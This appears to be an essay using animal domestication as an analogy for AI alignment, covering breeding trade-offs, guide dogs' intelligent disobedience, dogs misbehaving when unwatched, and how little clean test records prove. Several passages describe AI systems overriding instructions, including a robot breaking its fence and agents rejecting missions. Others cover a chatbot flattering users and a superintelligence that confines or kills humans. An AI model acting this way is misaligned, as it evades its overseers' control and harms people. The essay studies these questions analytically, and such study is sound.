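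In a commercial trial that Ellen and colleagues describe, selection was weak because breeders had to mate the birds before most of the survival results were in. The line they bred for high survival outlived an unselected line by 13 days in the first generation and 19 in the sixth, but lived 12 days less in the fifth. Two decades after Muir published his results, Weeks, Lambton and Williams (2016) analysed 3,851 flocks in *Implications for Welfare, Productivity and Sustainability of the Variation in Reported Levels* and found that flocks with intact beaks still had higher mortality than those with trimmed beaks. In free-range flocks, mortality averaged 10 per cent but ranged from 0 to 69 per cent. Breeding companies now do something closer to what Muir did. WATTAgNet's *Genomic selection programs prepare today's layers for varied environments* describes companies testing groups of hens with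 the same father on different farms, and reports that survival responds to selection better than egg production or temperament.

Writers documented double muscling in cattle in the nineteenth century, yet *Welfare of beef cattle* (2025) reports that vets still perform planned caesareans in about 90 per cent of double-muscled Belgian Blue births. As a remedy, it describes breeding only from bulls with one copy of the mutation. Breeders can also select for a wider pelvis. If a one-copy bull mates with a cow that has no copies, no calf inherits two. But where every animal in a breed has two copies, breeders would first have to bring in cattle from outside and accept less muscular offspring. Early caesareans produce vigorous calves, which reduces the pressure on breeders to make that change.

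Broiler companies select against leg disorders while trying to keep the fast growth that causes them. About 94 per cent of British broilers still belonged to fast-growing breeds in 2020, according to *Slow and steady wins the race*, and *Impact of Growth Rate on the Welfare of Broilers* (2024) finds that faster growth is still strongly linked to poor walking. Slower-growing birds are available, and *Animal-based welfare indicators of 4 slow-growing broiler genotypes* (2019) assesses four types for a welfare label. Such birds usually walk better, although in one study they had more breast blisters. They also take longer to reach the same weight, so choosing them means giving up some of the growth rate that breeders achieved.

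Kennel clubs have only recently introduced breathing tests for flat-faced dogs. The Finnish Kennel Club's test includes exercise, a veterinary examination and a check for narrow nostrils. Britain's Royal Kennel Club and the University of Cambridge launched a similar scheme in 2019, which grades dogs from 0 to 3 and treats grades 2 and 3 as illness (*Quantitative genetic analysis of respiratory function and related traits*, 2026). Lilja-Maula, Mäki and colleagues say in *Evaluation of brachycephalic obstructive airway syndrome breeding test results in Finland* (2024) that nobody yet knows how such schemes have affected the breeds' health.

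Testing alone may not be enough. *Breeding French bulldogs so that they breathe well* (2019) says that the dogs healthy enough to breed must still be genetically varied enough. If only a tenth of a breed qualified, a strict rule would leave few parents and increase inbreeding. Breeders could relax the rule or cross their dogs with longer-nosed breeds, but crossing would change the face that buyers want.

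Many buyers of flat-faced dogs already know about the breeds' health problems. Bognár and colleagues cite research in which this knowledge did not make enthusiasts any less positive about the breeds. According to *Selection for Short-Nose and Small Size Creates a Behavioural Trade-Off in Dogs* (2025), 93 per cent of owners were likely to choose the same breed again. Some governments have therefore tried to regulate or ban flat-faced breeds.

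## Whether a tame animal counts as aligned

Breeders have produced animals that behave better towards people than their wild relatives do, but good behaviour alone does not make an agent aligned. "Aligned" could mean at least five things for an animal, and most domestic animals are aligned in some of these senses but not others.

### Five meanings

An animal might count as aligned because:

- it neither fears nor attacks people;
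- it obeys the commands it has learned;
- it is attached to particular people;
- it wants what its keeper wants;
- it accepts correction, letting people stop it, retrain it or take it out of service.

Under the fourth meaning, a dog counts as aligned if it wants its owner's aims to succeed. Wanting the same thing as its owner is not enough, because if both want the last sausage, they are rivals.

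| | No fear or attack | Obeys | Attached | Wants what keeper wants | Accepts correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | Mostly | Very little | Weakly | No | Tolerates handling |
| Tame fox | Yes | Untrained | Seeks people out | No evidence | Little evidence |
| Pet dog | Usually | Usually | Yes | Disputed | Usually |
| Guide dog | Yes | Unless it is dangerous | Yes | Perhaps, about safety | Yes |
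| Guard dog | Not with strangers | Its household | Yes | Perhaps, about intruders | From its household |

A docile cow lets people move and examine her, but she does not know what the farmer is trying to achieve. She may walk quietly into a slaughterhouse because she does not know what happens there. An agent that accepts shutdown without understanding it is little evidence of how an agent that understands shutdown would respond. The elite foxes in Siberia sought human company, but the team deliberately left them untrained, so the experiment provides little evidence about obedience or correction. A guard dog threatens strangers because its household wants it to, but it may not distinguish a burglar from a neighbour's child.

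Pet dogs do fairly well at accepting correction. In the rope-pulling experiment, most of them let a person keep the end they preferred, while nearly all the wolves stole it. *Life experience rather than domestication accounts for dogs' increased oxytocin release* (Wirobski, Range and colleagues, 2021) reports that dogs licked their lips, yawned or shook themselves 1.4 times a minute while people petted them, and wolves 0.5 times. These can be signs of stress, but a subordinate dog or wolf also licks its lips when greeting a dominant one. The team tentatively concluded that the dogs were being submissive.

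### When a guide dog refuses

At a kerb, a blind handler listens to the traffic and says "forward" when it moves parallel to the crossing. The dog watches for cars that turn or run the lights, and stays put if crossing is unsafe. *Seeing Eye Dogs*, by the American guide-dog school The Seeing Eye, calls this "intelligent disobedience". The school also teaches dogs to refuse a command to step off the edge of a subway platform when no train is there.

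A guide dog that disobeys its handler to keep them safe is doing what the handler wants. In *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, Mirsky (2025) uses guide dogs as a model for AI systems and distinguishes a standing goal, such as keeping the handler safe, from the immediate instruction. In a model that Mirsky developed with Peter Stone, an agent interprets the instruction, infers how the person plans to carry it out, and checks whether the plan conflicts with the standing goal. If it does, the agent can ask a question, propose another plan or refuse.

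The Israel Guide Dog Center's *What Is Intelligent Disobedience?* (2025) explains that trainers wait until a dog has mastered the basics, then stage a hazard such as a reversing car, give a command, and reward the dog if it disobeys for the right reason. A dog could learn from this to ignore "forward" when a car is moving, without understanding injury or wanting to prevent it. Testing whether it wants to prevent injury would require dangers quite unlike those in training. Mirsky's example of the fuller ability is a robot that could safely take the next turn but proposes a different route because that turn leads to a crossing its handler cannot manage.

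Refusing a command also differs from resisting correction. A handler whose dog will not move can still wait, turn back or return the dog for more training. Mirsky's scale of disobedience includes much more extreme cases. Near the top, a warehouse robot breaks through its confining fence to carry explosives away from a fire, and at the top, an agent rejects its mission altogether. Once the robot has broken the fence, people have lost a means of control and must rely on its judgement that there was a fire. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (2026) models a milder case, in which a follower can block a leader's harmful instructions. The follower prevents harm even when no safe route exists, but the hazards in the model never change, unlike those on a street.

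### Would a dog free a trapped owner?

One way to test whether dogs want their owners' aims to succeed is to put an owner in trouble that only the dog can end. Van Bourg, Patterson and Wynne (2020), in *Pet dogs (Canis lupus familiaris) release their trapped and distressed owners*, did this with 60 pet dogs untrained for the task. The owner sat in a large box behind a light foam-board door, calling "help" or "help me" in a distressed voice. The dog had two minutes to move the door.

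Each dog also took two control tests, in varying order. In the food test, the experimenter dropped treats into the box to see whether the dog could open the box when it had a reason to. In the reading test, the owner sat in the box and calmly read a magazine aloud, at the same volume and pace as the cries for help. Dogs that only wanted company should free their owners as often in the reading test as in the distress test.

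| Dogs | Freed a distressed owner | Freed a reading owner |
|---|---|---|
| 19 that opened the box for food | 16 | 13 |
| 41 that did not | 4 | 3 |
| All 60 | 20 | 16 |

Only a third of the dogs freed a distressed owner, but many of the others probably did not know how to open the box. Of the 19 that had opened it to get food, 16 also freed their distressed owner. They may have mostly wanted company, since 13 of the same 19 also freed an owner who was reading.

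The evidence for a further motive is that 20 dogs freed a distressed owner and 16 freed one who was reading. Van Bourg and colleagues found this four-dog difference statistically significant in a model that allowed for each dog's ability and the order of the tests. But suppose that exactly four dogs freed their owner in only one of these two tests, and that all four did so when the owner was distressed. If chance alone decided which test it was for each dog, all four would still free their owner in the same test one time in eight (2 × 0.5⁴). The result therefore depends heavily on the statistical model.

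The dogs also seemed more upset when their owners called for help. On a scale from −1 to 4, their signs of stress and activity averaged 1.89 in the distress test and 1.47 in the reading test. Dogs were calmer in the reading test when it came later, but they were no calmer when the distress test came later. Van Bourg and colleagues attribute this to emotional contagion, in which one individual's distress produces distress in another. *Emotional Contagion From Humans to Dogs Is Facilitated by Duration of Ownership* links such contagion to how long a dog has lived with its owner, so experience as well as breeding may contribute to it.

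A dog might open the box to relieve its own discomfort or to be with its owner again, and Van Bourg and colleagues do not claim that the dogs were altruistic. In some earlier experiments they review, dogs did not seek help from a bystander when their owners faked a heart attack or lay under a fallen bookcase. In another, dogs gave food to dogs they knew but not to people. In *Dogs distinguish authentic human emotions without being empathic*, dogs spent more time in the owner's half of the room when the owner was genuinely sad, but did not approach or touch the owner more often. Dogs evidently notice distress, but there is little evidence that they want to relieve it for the person's sake.

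### Attachment and oxytocin

There is better evidence that dogs become attached to particular people. *The Role of Oxytocin in the Dog–Owner Relationship* (Marshall-Pescini, Schaebs and colleagues, 2019) reviews experiments that compare a dog's bond with its owner to a young child's attachment to its mother. Dogs explored and played more when their owner was present, and they solved a problem more often when their owner was there than when a stranger was. They also showed less stress in a threatening situation if their owner was nearby.

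Wolves can also form bonds with the people who raise them. Wirobski and colleagues compared 11 dogs and 10 wolves that people had raised by hand and then kept in packs. The dogs spent 88 per cent of a petting session in contact with a person who had raised them and 69 per cent with an acquaintance. For the wolves, the figures were 73 and 32 per cent. Three wolves avoided the acquaintance entirely, while every dog made contact. Domestication may have increased dogs' friendliness to people in general more than their devotion to one person, although the overall difference in contact time between the species was not statistically clear.

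Some researchers have looked for the basis of the bond in oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding between mothers and infants. *Oxytocin-gaze positive loop and the coevolution of human-dog bonds*, by Miho Nagasawa and colleagues (2015), measured oxytocin in the urine of owners and dogs before and after they spent half an hour together. It rose in dogs that gazed at their owners for a long time and in those owners, but not in hand-reared wolves or their owners. In a second experiment, the researchers gave dogs oxytocin through the nose. Female dogs then gazed at their owners more, and the owners' oxytocin rose. The researchers proposed a loop in which a dog's gaze raises its owner's oxytocin, the owner becomes more affectionate, and this affection raises the dog's oxytocin. They suggested that the loop helped dogs and people evolve together.

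Other researchers soon questioned the comparison with wolves. Kekecs, Szollosi and colleagues (2016) reanalysed the data and found that the owner's sex had a larger effect on the change in oxytocin than the animal's species did. Women made up 82 per cent of the dog owners but only 55 per cent of the wolf owners. The study also included only 11 wolves. Even if gaze had mattered as much for wolves as for dogs, a sample of that size would have missed the effect 71 per cent of the time. Fiset and Plourde (2015) objected that at least one of the researchers had taken part with his own two dogs, and suggested that individual dogs might learn to gaze at people because it is rewarding.

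Attempts to find the same hormonal response have had mixed results:

- Marshall-Pescini and colleagues tested 20 dogs and their owners and found no overall rise in either after 15 minutes of cuddling. Oxytocin rose by more than 10 per cent in eight of the dogs, but it also did so in eight dogs whose owners ignored them and stroked a toy dog.
- Wirobski and colleagues found that petting had no effect on oxytocin in pack-living dogs or wolves, whose levels were highest after food. In ten pet dogs, more contact with the owner went with more oxytocin, so they attribute the response to life as a pet and not to domestication.
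- Nagasawa, Ogawa and colleagues (2017), in *Intranasal Oxytocin Treatment Increases Eye-Gaze Behavior toward the Owner*, confirmed one step of the loop in Japanese breeds that are genetically close to wolves. Dogs given oxytocin gazed at their owners more.
- *Effects of human-animal interaction on salivary and urinary oxytocin* (2024) reports that oxytocin in saliva rose in children's own dogs but fell in an unfamiliar dog.

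A long gaze may not be a sign of contentment. *Dogs showed lower parasympathetic activity during mutual gazing while owners did not* found that the calming branch of dogs' nervous systems was less active when they looked at their owners than at strangers. Measuring oxytocin is another problem. Marshall-Pescini's team got inconsistent values when they reanalysed stored urine, and *A scoping review on salivary oxytocin and vasopressin measurement in the dog* (2025) found that results from saliva varied widely and depended partly on the method.

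Even a reliable oxytocin loop would be evidence only of attachment, because two individuals can enjoy each other's company without either wanting the other to achieve its goals.

### Whether dogs exploit people

Some writers think the bond benefits dogs at people's expense. MacLean and Hare (2015), in *Dogs hijack the human bonding pathway*, interpret the gaze study as a sign that dogs take advantage of feelings that evolved for the care of children. The psychologist John Archer (1997), in *Reigning cats and dogs*, goes further, classing pets as social parasites. He compares them to a beetle that lives in ant colonies and imitates the touch and smell signals that govern the ants' social behaviour, so the ants care for it. Pets with big eyes and chubby cheeks similarly trigger people's parental responses, and owners then spend time and money on them that could have gone to children or other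 relatives. Stephen Budiansky, in PBS's *The Truth About Dogs*, says that very few dogs earn their keep.

Archer stresses that the manipulation is evolutionary, not conscious. He also measures the harm to owners as lost reproductive success, but most owners don't keep pets to improve their reproductive success. If an owner wants companionship and gets it, the dog has served the owner's aims even if it has lowered the owner's fitness.

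Selection by human approval does have the weakness this argument describes. It favours any animal that people warm to, whether or not the animal wishes them well. Mirsky describes a similar fault in ChatGPT, which became so agreeable that its developer, OpenAI, added tests for flattery.

### The case for dogs and the objections

*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, a forum about AI and rationality, takes a more favourable view of dogs. It argues that dogs shouldn't be judged by whether they pursue reproductive fitness, because people bred them to behave well in human company. Judged by that behaviour, dogs are "somewhat reassuring". Many breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted, and those that do were mostly bred for aggression.

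The post also cites hormonal evidence, which is weaker. It says dogs evolved strong oxytocin responses to human faces and lower resting cortisol, a stress hormone, than wolves. But when Wirobski and colleagues compared dogs and wolves with similar upbringings, human contact did not raise oxytocin in either, and the dogs had higher stress hormone levels.

One objection to calling dogs aligned is that they cannot understand most human aims. An owner may want to finish a degree or see a fair election, and no breeder could make a dog want either. When a dog serves an aim it cannot understand, people have usually arranged for it to do so by pursuing something it wants. A sheepdog likes to gather sheep, and the farmer uses this to get lambs to market.

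A dog may also behave well because it depends on people, who provide its food and company, decide whether it breeds, and may kill it if it bites. Good behavior is therefore usually in its interest, whatever its aims. How dogs behave when nobody is watching is some evidence of those aims, but even an unwatched dog has little power to use. Physical weakness cannot be the whole explanation, since a mastiff could kill its sleeping owner and almost never does, but it would also gain nothing by killing the person who feeds it.

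An animal's loyalty to its owner can also endanger other people. A guard dog that serves a criminal household well is aligned with its keeper but dangerous to the neighbours. An AI system that matched its user's aims perfectly could endanger other people in the same way.

Someone who considers dogs aligned could reply that people do not need dogs to care about matters such as elections. A guide dog only has to want a few things consistently, such as safe footing and its handler's approval. An AI system with equally modest and reliable aims might be all that its users need.

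This answers the complaint that dogs share few human aims well. It is less convincing about dependence, because a reliable agent would have to keep its aims even when it no longer needed people. It also does not resolve the case of the guard dog, whose aims may be both modest and reliable. Modest aims can also have large effects when a powerful agent pursues them.

### A superintelligence with a dog's psychology

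The LessWrong post explores that possibility by imagining a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, with a dog's psychology. This separates a dog's motives from its weakness.

Suppose the superintelligence wants company, play and affection from someone like an owner. An ordinary dog can get these only by staying on good terms with the people around it, but a superintelligence could create better owners, who never leave for work, never tire of throwing a ball and love it more deeply than a human could. In the post's scenario, it builds a utopia for superintelligent dogs and their ideal companions. It might ignore humanity, forcibly change people, or kill them by covering the world with its projects.

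The imagined dog could stop benefiting people without hating anyone or acquiring new desires. Its desires used to benefit people because only people could satisfy them, and now something else can. Contraception similarly let people satisfy sexual desire without reproducing.

Whether a tame dog counts as aligned depends largely on what it is attached to. If a dog loves a set of cues, such as a warm voice and a hand that feeds it, a better source of those cues could replace its owner. If it loves one individual, it would have a reason to keep that person alive, though perhaps confined and always in its sight, but no similar reason to protect anyone else. It is unclear which description fits real dogs. They prefer their owners to strangers in many tests, but many also settle with a new family after time in a shelter. In Wirobski's experiment, pet dogs spent 77 per cent of the session in contact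 with their owners and 62 per cent with an acquaintance, a difference that was not statistically significant.

In *Ant-Aligned Humans*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines people who are aligned with ants. They would do what the ants wanted, as defined by the ants' own concepts, rather than simply care for them as people thought best. By this standard, keeping an owner safe and comfortable would not be enough for alignment. Conitzer worries that the weaker party's concepts may be too limited to provide useful guidance. Dog owners already face this problem when they choose surgery for an animal that cannot understand it. A superintelligence might have to make similar choices for people.

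A superintelligent dog could represent human aims, which would remove one of the objections to dogs. But it might not adopt those aims, just as people did not adopt inclusive fitness as a goal. The post replies that anyone breeding dogs up to superintelligence would have plenty of time to select for a deeper concern with human values. This assumes that the dogs' abilities would grow slowly enough for breeders to keep correcting the dogs' aims, whereas the speed-mismatch worry is that abilities would grow too fast for that.

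### Whose interests alignment serves

All five meanings judge an animal by what people want from it, so an aligned animal can still have a bad life. A flat-faced dog may please its owner but struggle to breathe. The biologist Raymond Coppinger writes in a book extract on the bookseller Powell's website that he suspects owners may not be biologically good for their pets.

Some defenders of domestication describe it as a contract in which animals exchanged their freedom for food and protection. The philosopher Clare Palmer criticised this idea in *The Idea of the Domesticated Animal Contract* (1997). A contract requires parties who can understand its terms and refuse them, and animals can do neither. Breeding weakens the comparison further, because one party keeps changing the other's nature. If breeders remove every dog that dislikes the work, the remaining dogs' contentment is poor evidence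 that the arrangement is fair. Still, those dogs may enjoy their lives, and they would not exist without the breeding programme.

Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka agree in *Zoopolis* (2011) that people wronged animals by domesticating them, but do not conclude that domestic species should die out. They deny that dependence is degrading in itself, and argue that domestic animals should count as fellow citizens, with people who know them well helping to interpret what they want. Animals could still do work that suits them, but Donaldson and Kymlicka object to training that moulds an animal to human purposes, including much of the training of assistance dogs. On this view, keepers have a duty to serve the animal's interests as well as their own, and the usual definition of alignment does not include such a duty.

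## How well tameness holds under new conditions

Breeders judge animals under a narrow range of conditions. The Siberian foxes were scored while an experimenter offered them food and tried to stroke them, and beef cattle are scored in a chute. An animal's tameness is robust if it also behaves well under conditions different from those in which its ancestors were selected. Yudkowsky argues that AI will have trouble under new conditions, because a goal that fits every case in training may differ from what the trainers want elsewhere. Domestic animals have faced at least four such changes: some grow up without people, many spend time unwatched, a few are provoked in ways no breeder tested, and some breed for generations without anyone selecting them.

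### Growing up without people

Freedman, King and Elliot (1961), in *Critical period in the social development of dogs*, kept litters of puppies with their mothers in fenced one-acre fields from 2 to 14 weeks of age. They took puppies indoors at different ages, played with them for a week and put them back. After five weeks of age, the puppies increasingly tended to withdraw from people. Puppies that had not had their week of play by 14 weeks withdrew so intensely that they could no longer form a normal relationship with a person.

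Although the ancestors of these domestic dogs had lived among people for thousands of years, about three months without human company made the dogs lastingly afraid of people. They had inherited a readiness to accept people, but it had no effect unless they met people early enough.

Such contact works best during a period called the socialisation window. *Canine Socialisation*, a 2022 review, gives the usual estimate of 3 to about 12 weeks of age. It adds that dogs raised in restrictive conditions in experiments in the 1950s and 1960s were less friendly to the experimenters and also coped badly with other dogs. Repeating those experiments would be unethical because the harm to the puppies lasts.

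Recent evidence concerns milder deprivation and is less clear. *Influence of early life adversity and breed on aggression and fear* (2025) reports that dogs that had bad experiences in their first six months were, on average, more fearful and aggressive than dogs that had them later. Breeding could explain part of that link if careless breeders also choose nervous parents. Researchers have also studied puppies that met few strangers because they were born during the COVID-19 lockdowns. An Italian survey, *Puppies Raised during the COVID-19 Lockdown Showed Fearful and Aggressive Behaviors* (2023), found a trend towards fear of people in adulthood. In Britain and Ireland, however, *Puppy Socialisation Experiences in Relation to Age and COVID-19 Lockdown Restrictions* (2024) found that lockdown changed puppies' experiences less than the researchers expected, and left the effects on adult behaviour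 for later work.

Selection seems to have reduced how much human contact an animal needs to become comfortable with people. The wolf puppies that Salomons and colleagues tested were warier of strangers than the dog puppies, despite having had far more human company. Selection can also give an animal more time to get used to people. Reed College's teaching page *Ontogeny* notes that the Siberian experiment shifted the foxes' critical periods for fear and bonding. In Trut's account, ordinary fox pups begin to show fear at about six weeks, and pups of the tame line at nine weeks or later.

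This dependence on early contact is easy to miss because almost every pet puppy grows up in a house. A breeder who raises all the animals the same way cannot tell from their test scores whether they would be tame after a different upbringing.

### Forbidden food and an absent owner

Dogs learn many rules that are separate from tameness, such as leaving food alone when told to. In *Domestic dogs (Canis familiaris) are sensitive to the attentional state of humans*, Call, Bräuer and colleagues (2003) tested whether such rules hold when nobody enforces them. An experimenter put a piece of food on the floor and forbade each of 12 dogs to take it. She then either watched the dog, closed her eyes, turned her back, played a computer game or left the room. When she watched, the dogs took less food and approached it less directly.

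Those dogs had little reason to take a stranger's commands seriously. Schwab and Huber (2006), in *Obey or Not Obey?*, tested 16 dogs in their own living rooms, with their owners giving the commands. Each owner told the dog to lie down, sometimes placed its favourite food 1.5 metres away, and then either watched the dog, read, watched television, turned away or left for a minute. The dogs stayed down best when their owner watched them. With food on the floor, they got up significantly more often when the owner left than when the owner watched.

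The 16 dogs were not typical, though. Schwab and Huber wanted animals that would respond to temptation, so they screened 41 dogs and dropped 13 that did not get up and take food within a minute of being left alone. Some of the 13 may have been well behaved and others merely timid or lazy. Experiments that screen dogs this way exaggerate how often an ordinary dog misbehaves in private.

When a person leaves or turns away, the dog also sees something different, so it might just be reacting to the sight of a face. Juliane Kaminski's team tried to test this in a 2013 study, which Huber and Lonardo review in *Canine perspective-taking* (2023). In the first experiment, a person forbade 28 dogs to take a piece of food, and the researchers used lamps to vary which part of the room was lit.

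| In the light | Trials in which the dog took the food |
|---|---|
| Neither person nor food | 83% |
| Person only | 66% |
| Food only | 60% |
| Both | 41% |

The dogs took the food about twice as often in the dark as in full light, although National Geographic (2013) reported that they took it four times as often. They also hesitated longer when the light fell on the food than when it fell only on the person. Once the person had gone, they took food in the light faster than food in the dark, so a dislike of bright places doesn't explain their hesitation. It apparently depended on whether the person could see the food.

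Dogs also take account of whether a person can hear them. In another experiment that Huber and Lonardo describe, 20 dogs could take forbidden food from a noisy container or a silent one. All the dogs chose the silent one when the person looked away, compared with 40 per cent when she was looking at them. Shelter dogs made the same distinction.

Breeding may affect how dogs handle such a choice. When researchers offered 171 dogs two forbidden treats, one hidden from the owner by an opaque barrier, about 64 per cent ate the hidden one first. Dogs bred to work independently, such as sled dogs and sight hounds, preferred the hidden treat, while dogs bred to work closely with people, such as shepherds and retrievers, showed no preference. The cooperative breeds may be less inclined to sneak, or they may pay less attention to what the barrier hides from the owner.

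### What dogs understand about being seen

Researchers disagree about whether dogs grasp that other individuals see things. A dog might have learned that people with open eyes and a clear view interfere, without understanding why. Udell, Dorey and Wynne (2011), in *Can your dog read your mind?*, favour this explanation. They found that dogs respond to some signs of attention and not to others, as one would expect if dogs learn each sign separately. They also found that wolves respond to human attention under some conditions, so the ability does not depend on domestication. In *Watching eyes do not stop dogs stealing food*, by Neilands, Hassall and colleagues (2020), dogs took food as quickly beside pictures of eyes as beside pictures of flowers.

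Two experiments from the same Vienna laboratory support different conclusions. In *Canine perspective taking*, Huber, van der Wolf and colleagues (2025) let each dog explore a room where it could see a woman chopping carrots from one feeding spot but not from another. She later forbade the dog to eat from plates at the two spots and left. While a recording of chopping played, 28 of 36 dogs went first to the plate that would have been out of her sight if she had been chopping. When street noise played instead, 20 of 37 did, which is close to chance. The dogs had combined a sound with a single earlier experience of the room. They may have reasoned about what she could see, or they may have avoided the spot from which they remembered seeing her.

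Lonardo, Putnik and colleagues (2024), in *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers*, removed that second possibility. They showed dogs two tunnels that differed on the outside only in colour. One had a transparent screen inside and the other had an opaque one, and the dogs learned which was which by looking through them. If the dogs could apply this experience to someone else, they should have stolen first from the place where the opaque screen blocked the experimenter's view. They showed no such preference, although great apes have passed comparable tests.

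The dog takes the food under either account, but the two accounts predict different failures. A dog that has learned rules will misjudge an unfamiliar kind of surveillance, such as a camera, whereas an animal that understood seeing could work out where any new system had a blind spot. On present evidence, dogs use familiar cues flexibly but have not shown this more general ability.

The effect of being watched also depends on how people train dogs and run the test. In *Striking global similarities in dog–human interactions*, Bräuer, Bender and colleagues (2026) tested hunting dogs in Germany, Mongolia, Madagascar, Peru and Vanuatu. The dogs behaved no differently when their owner's eyes were open than when they were closed, possibly because owners were less consistent than an experimenter in forbidding the food. Dogs in Madagascar were particularly obedient when told not to take the food,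 while two thirds of those in Peru ignored the command.

The dogs in these experiments stole food but showed no hostility, even when unwatched. Their tolerance of people therefore held up better than their obedience, perhaps partly because of how people select animals. People remember which dog bit them, but an owner often cannot tell which dog stole food, so biting is easier to select against. In the fox test an experimenter was always present, so the breeders could not have selected for good behaviour in the absence of people.

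### Bites and deaths

A family dog may live for years without anyone stepping on it in the dark or a toddler reaching into its food bowl. Injury statistics give some idea of how often tameness fails when such things happen. Carrier Management (2025), an insurance publication, reports that the United States has nearly 90 million dogs and that dogs bite more than 4.5 million people there each year. If each bite came from a different dog, about one dog in 20 would bite someone each year. The true share is probably lower because some dogs bite repeatedly. The bite estimate is also old, dating back to a survey from the early 2000s. *Fatal Dog Attacks in Italy (2009–2025)* reports that about 885,000 of the bites need medical attention.

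Deaths are much rarer. *Number of Deaths Resulting from Being Bitten or Struck by a Dog* (2023), from the CDC, the American public health agency, counts 468 between 2011 and 2021. That is an average of 43 a year, with a low of 31 in 2016 and a high of 81 in 2021. The Italian paper gives an American average of 20, less than half the official average. For Italy, *Small Animal Veterinarians' Perceptions and Practices in Dog Aggression Prevention in Italy* (2026) cites 54 deaths in 17 years and about 9 million owned dogs at present.

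Cattle are harder to assess because American death records group them with horses and other large mammals. Langley and Kearney (2025), in *Animal-Related Fatalities in the United States (2018-2023)*, count 1,604 deaths caused by animals over six years. Dogs caused 26.2 per cent, or about 70 a year, and "other mammals" caused 28.6 per cent, or about 76 a year. The country has roughly 90 million cattle, so even if cattle caused every death in that group, the rate would be below one per million animals a year.

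| Animals | Deaths per year | Deaths per million animals per year |
|---|---|---|
| US dogs, 2011–2021 | 43 | 0.5 |
| US dogs, 2021 | 81 | 0.9 |
| Italian dogs, 2009–2025 | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| US cattle, 2018–2023 | At most 76 | At most 0.8 |

The rates are approximate, since they use recent animal numbers for the whole of each period. They also don't show that cattle are as safe as dogs, because cattle cause their deaths in far fewer hours of contact with people. Most dogs share a home with people, while a beef cow may go weeks without anyone touching her. The dangerous cattle are often bulls or cows with young calves. A cow that stands quietly in a chute may still charge a walker who comes between her and her calf.

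Fences, leads and the killing of dangerous animals also help keep the figures low. Selection is therefore only part of the reason, and the statistics don't show how large a part.

### How little a clean record proves

Suppose an animal has a fixed probability p of attacking in any one test, and the tests are independent. The probability that it passes n tests without an attack is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest attack rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians set this probability at 5 per cent:

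(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, n tests without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. A kennel that ran 1,000 tests without a bite could rule out rates above 0.3 per cent, or one bite in about 330 tests. The approximation is poor for a handful of tests. By the exact equation, a fox that never bit in six monthly tests might still bite in up to 39 per cent of such encounters.

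Fatal dog attacks are far too rare to test for. If 90 million American dogs each spend every day around people, that is about 33 billion dog-days a year, with one bite per 7,300 dog-days and one death per 760 million. To show that a new breed killed people no more often than that, its breeders would need about 2.3 billion dog-days without a death, which would require watching more than six million dogs for a year.

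The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble the situations that matter. A thousand calm responses to stroking put no limit on the chance that a dog will bite when a child falls on it. Breeders can stage harsher tests, but only for provocations they have thought of.

Breeders cannot select directly against fatal attacks, which happen once a year among two million dogs, because almost no breeder will ever see one. They can reject dogs that growl or snap, since those behaviors are common enough to select on, but this will make fatal attacks rarer only to the extent that the same genes contribute to both.

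### Reactive and proactive aggression

That condition may fail if there is more than one kind of aggression, and the primatologist Richard Wrangham distinguishes two. Reactive aggression is a hot-tempered or frightened response to a threat or frustration, with the immediate aim of making the provocation stop, as when a man hits someone for spilling his drink. Proactive aggression is a deliberate attack on a chosen target for some gain, with little sign of anger, as when a hired killer carries out a murder.

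Wrangham thinks that species become domesticated through selection against aggression. Del Savio and Mameli explain that he applies this to bonobos and humans too, although neither had a breeder. Humans are his main evidence that impulsive and planned aggression can evolve separately. Compared with chimpanzees, people rarely lash out at those around them, yet they plan ambushes, executions and wars. He suggests that early human groups jointly killed men who bullied the rest, so that planned violence selected against impulsive violence. This is hard to test, since such killings leave little trace. The distinction between the two kinds of aggression has better support. In experiments on cats, for example, stimulating different parts of the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, produced either a hissing, defensive attack or a quiet, predatory one.

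The tameness test for foxes presents a caged fox with a mild threat, an approaching hand. Foxes that panic or bite fail, so the next generation inherits less reactive aggression. But a fox gains nothing by attacking the hand, so one that would attack for gain would pass as easily as a gentle one. The chute test for cattle has the same limitation.

Dogs that are calm around people can still attack. Many that are gentle with children will chase and kill sheep, and a well-trained police dog bites on command and lets go when told. Neither behavior is quite proactive aggression in Wrangham's sense, because chasing sheep is hunting and a person chooses the police dog's target. But breeding for tameness evidently did not remove dogs' capacity to attack without fear or anger.

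This gap in the tests has done little harm, probably because dogs and cattle can't plan much and gain almost nothing by killing people. The same tests would be much less reassuring for an animal that could plan.

### When nobody selects

When animals turn feral, breeders no longer select them, but this alone does not make the population revert towards its wild ancestors. By the breeder's equation, a trait is not expected to change between generations if there is no selection on it. Tameness declines only if wary animals leave more young than tame ones, if chance removes the genetic variants that contribute to it, or if the population interbreeds with wild relatives.

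Tameness could decline slowly. Suppose breeders have shifted it by 5 standard deviations and it has a heritability of 0.35. If natural selection then favours wariness at an intensity of 0.13, the median that Kingsolver and colleagues found in the wild, tameness falls by 0.13 × 0.35 = 0.046 standard deviations each generation. At that rate, losing the full 5 standard deviations would take about 110 generations. Where hunters shoot every animal that lets them come close, selection would be far stronger and the decline much faster.

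Behaviour can change much sooner than that, because the young of feral animals miss their socialisation window. Kittens born to feral mothers usually hide from people and hiss at them, but most become ordinary pets if someone takes them in and handles them before they are about eight weeks old. Adults from the same colony rarely become pets. The fear takes only one generation to appear and one to largely disappear, which is too fast for genetic change to explain.

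Researchers have to raise feral and domestic young in the same way to separate genes from upbringing, as the Siberian team did when it swapped newborn pups between tame and aggressive mothers. Dingoes come closest to a long-running test. Their ancestors were domestic dogs that reached Australia at least 3,000 years ago, and most have bred in the wild since. Adult dingoes avoid people and, like wolves, breed once a year, whereas most dogs can breed twice. Yet hundreds of generations in the wild did not remove their capacity to bond with people who reared them. Aboriginal Australians took pups from wild dens and raised them as companions, although many of these animals returned to the bush when they matured.

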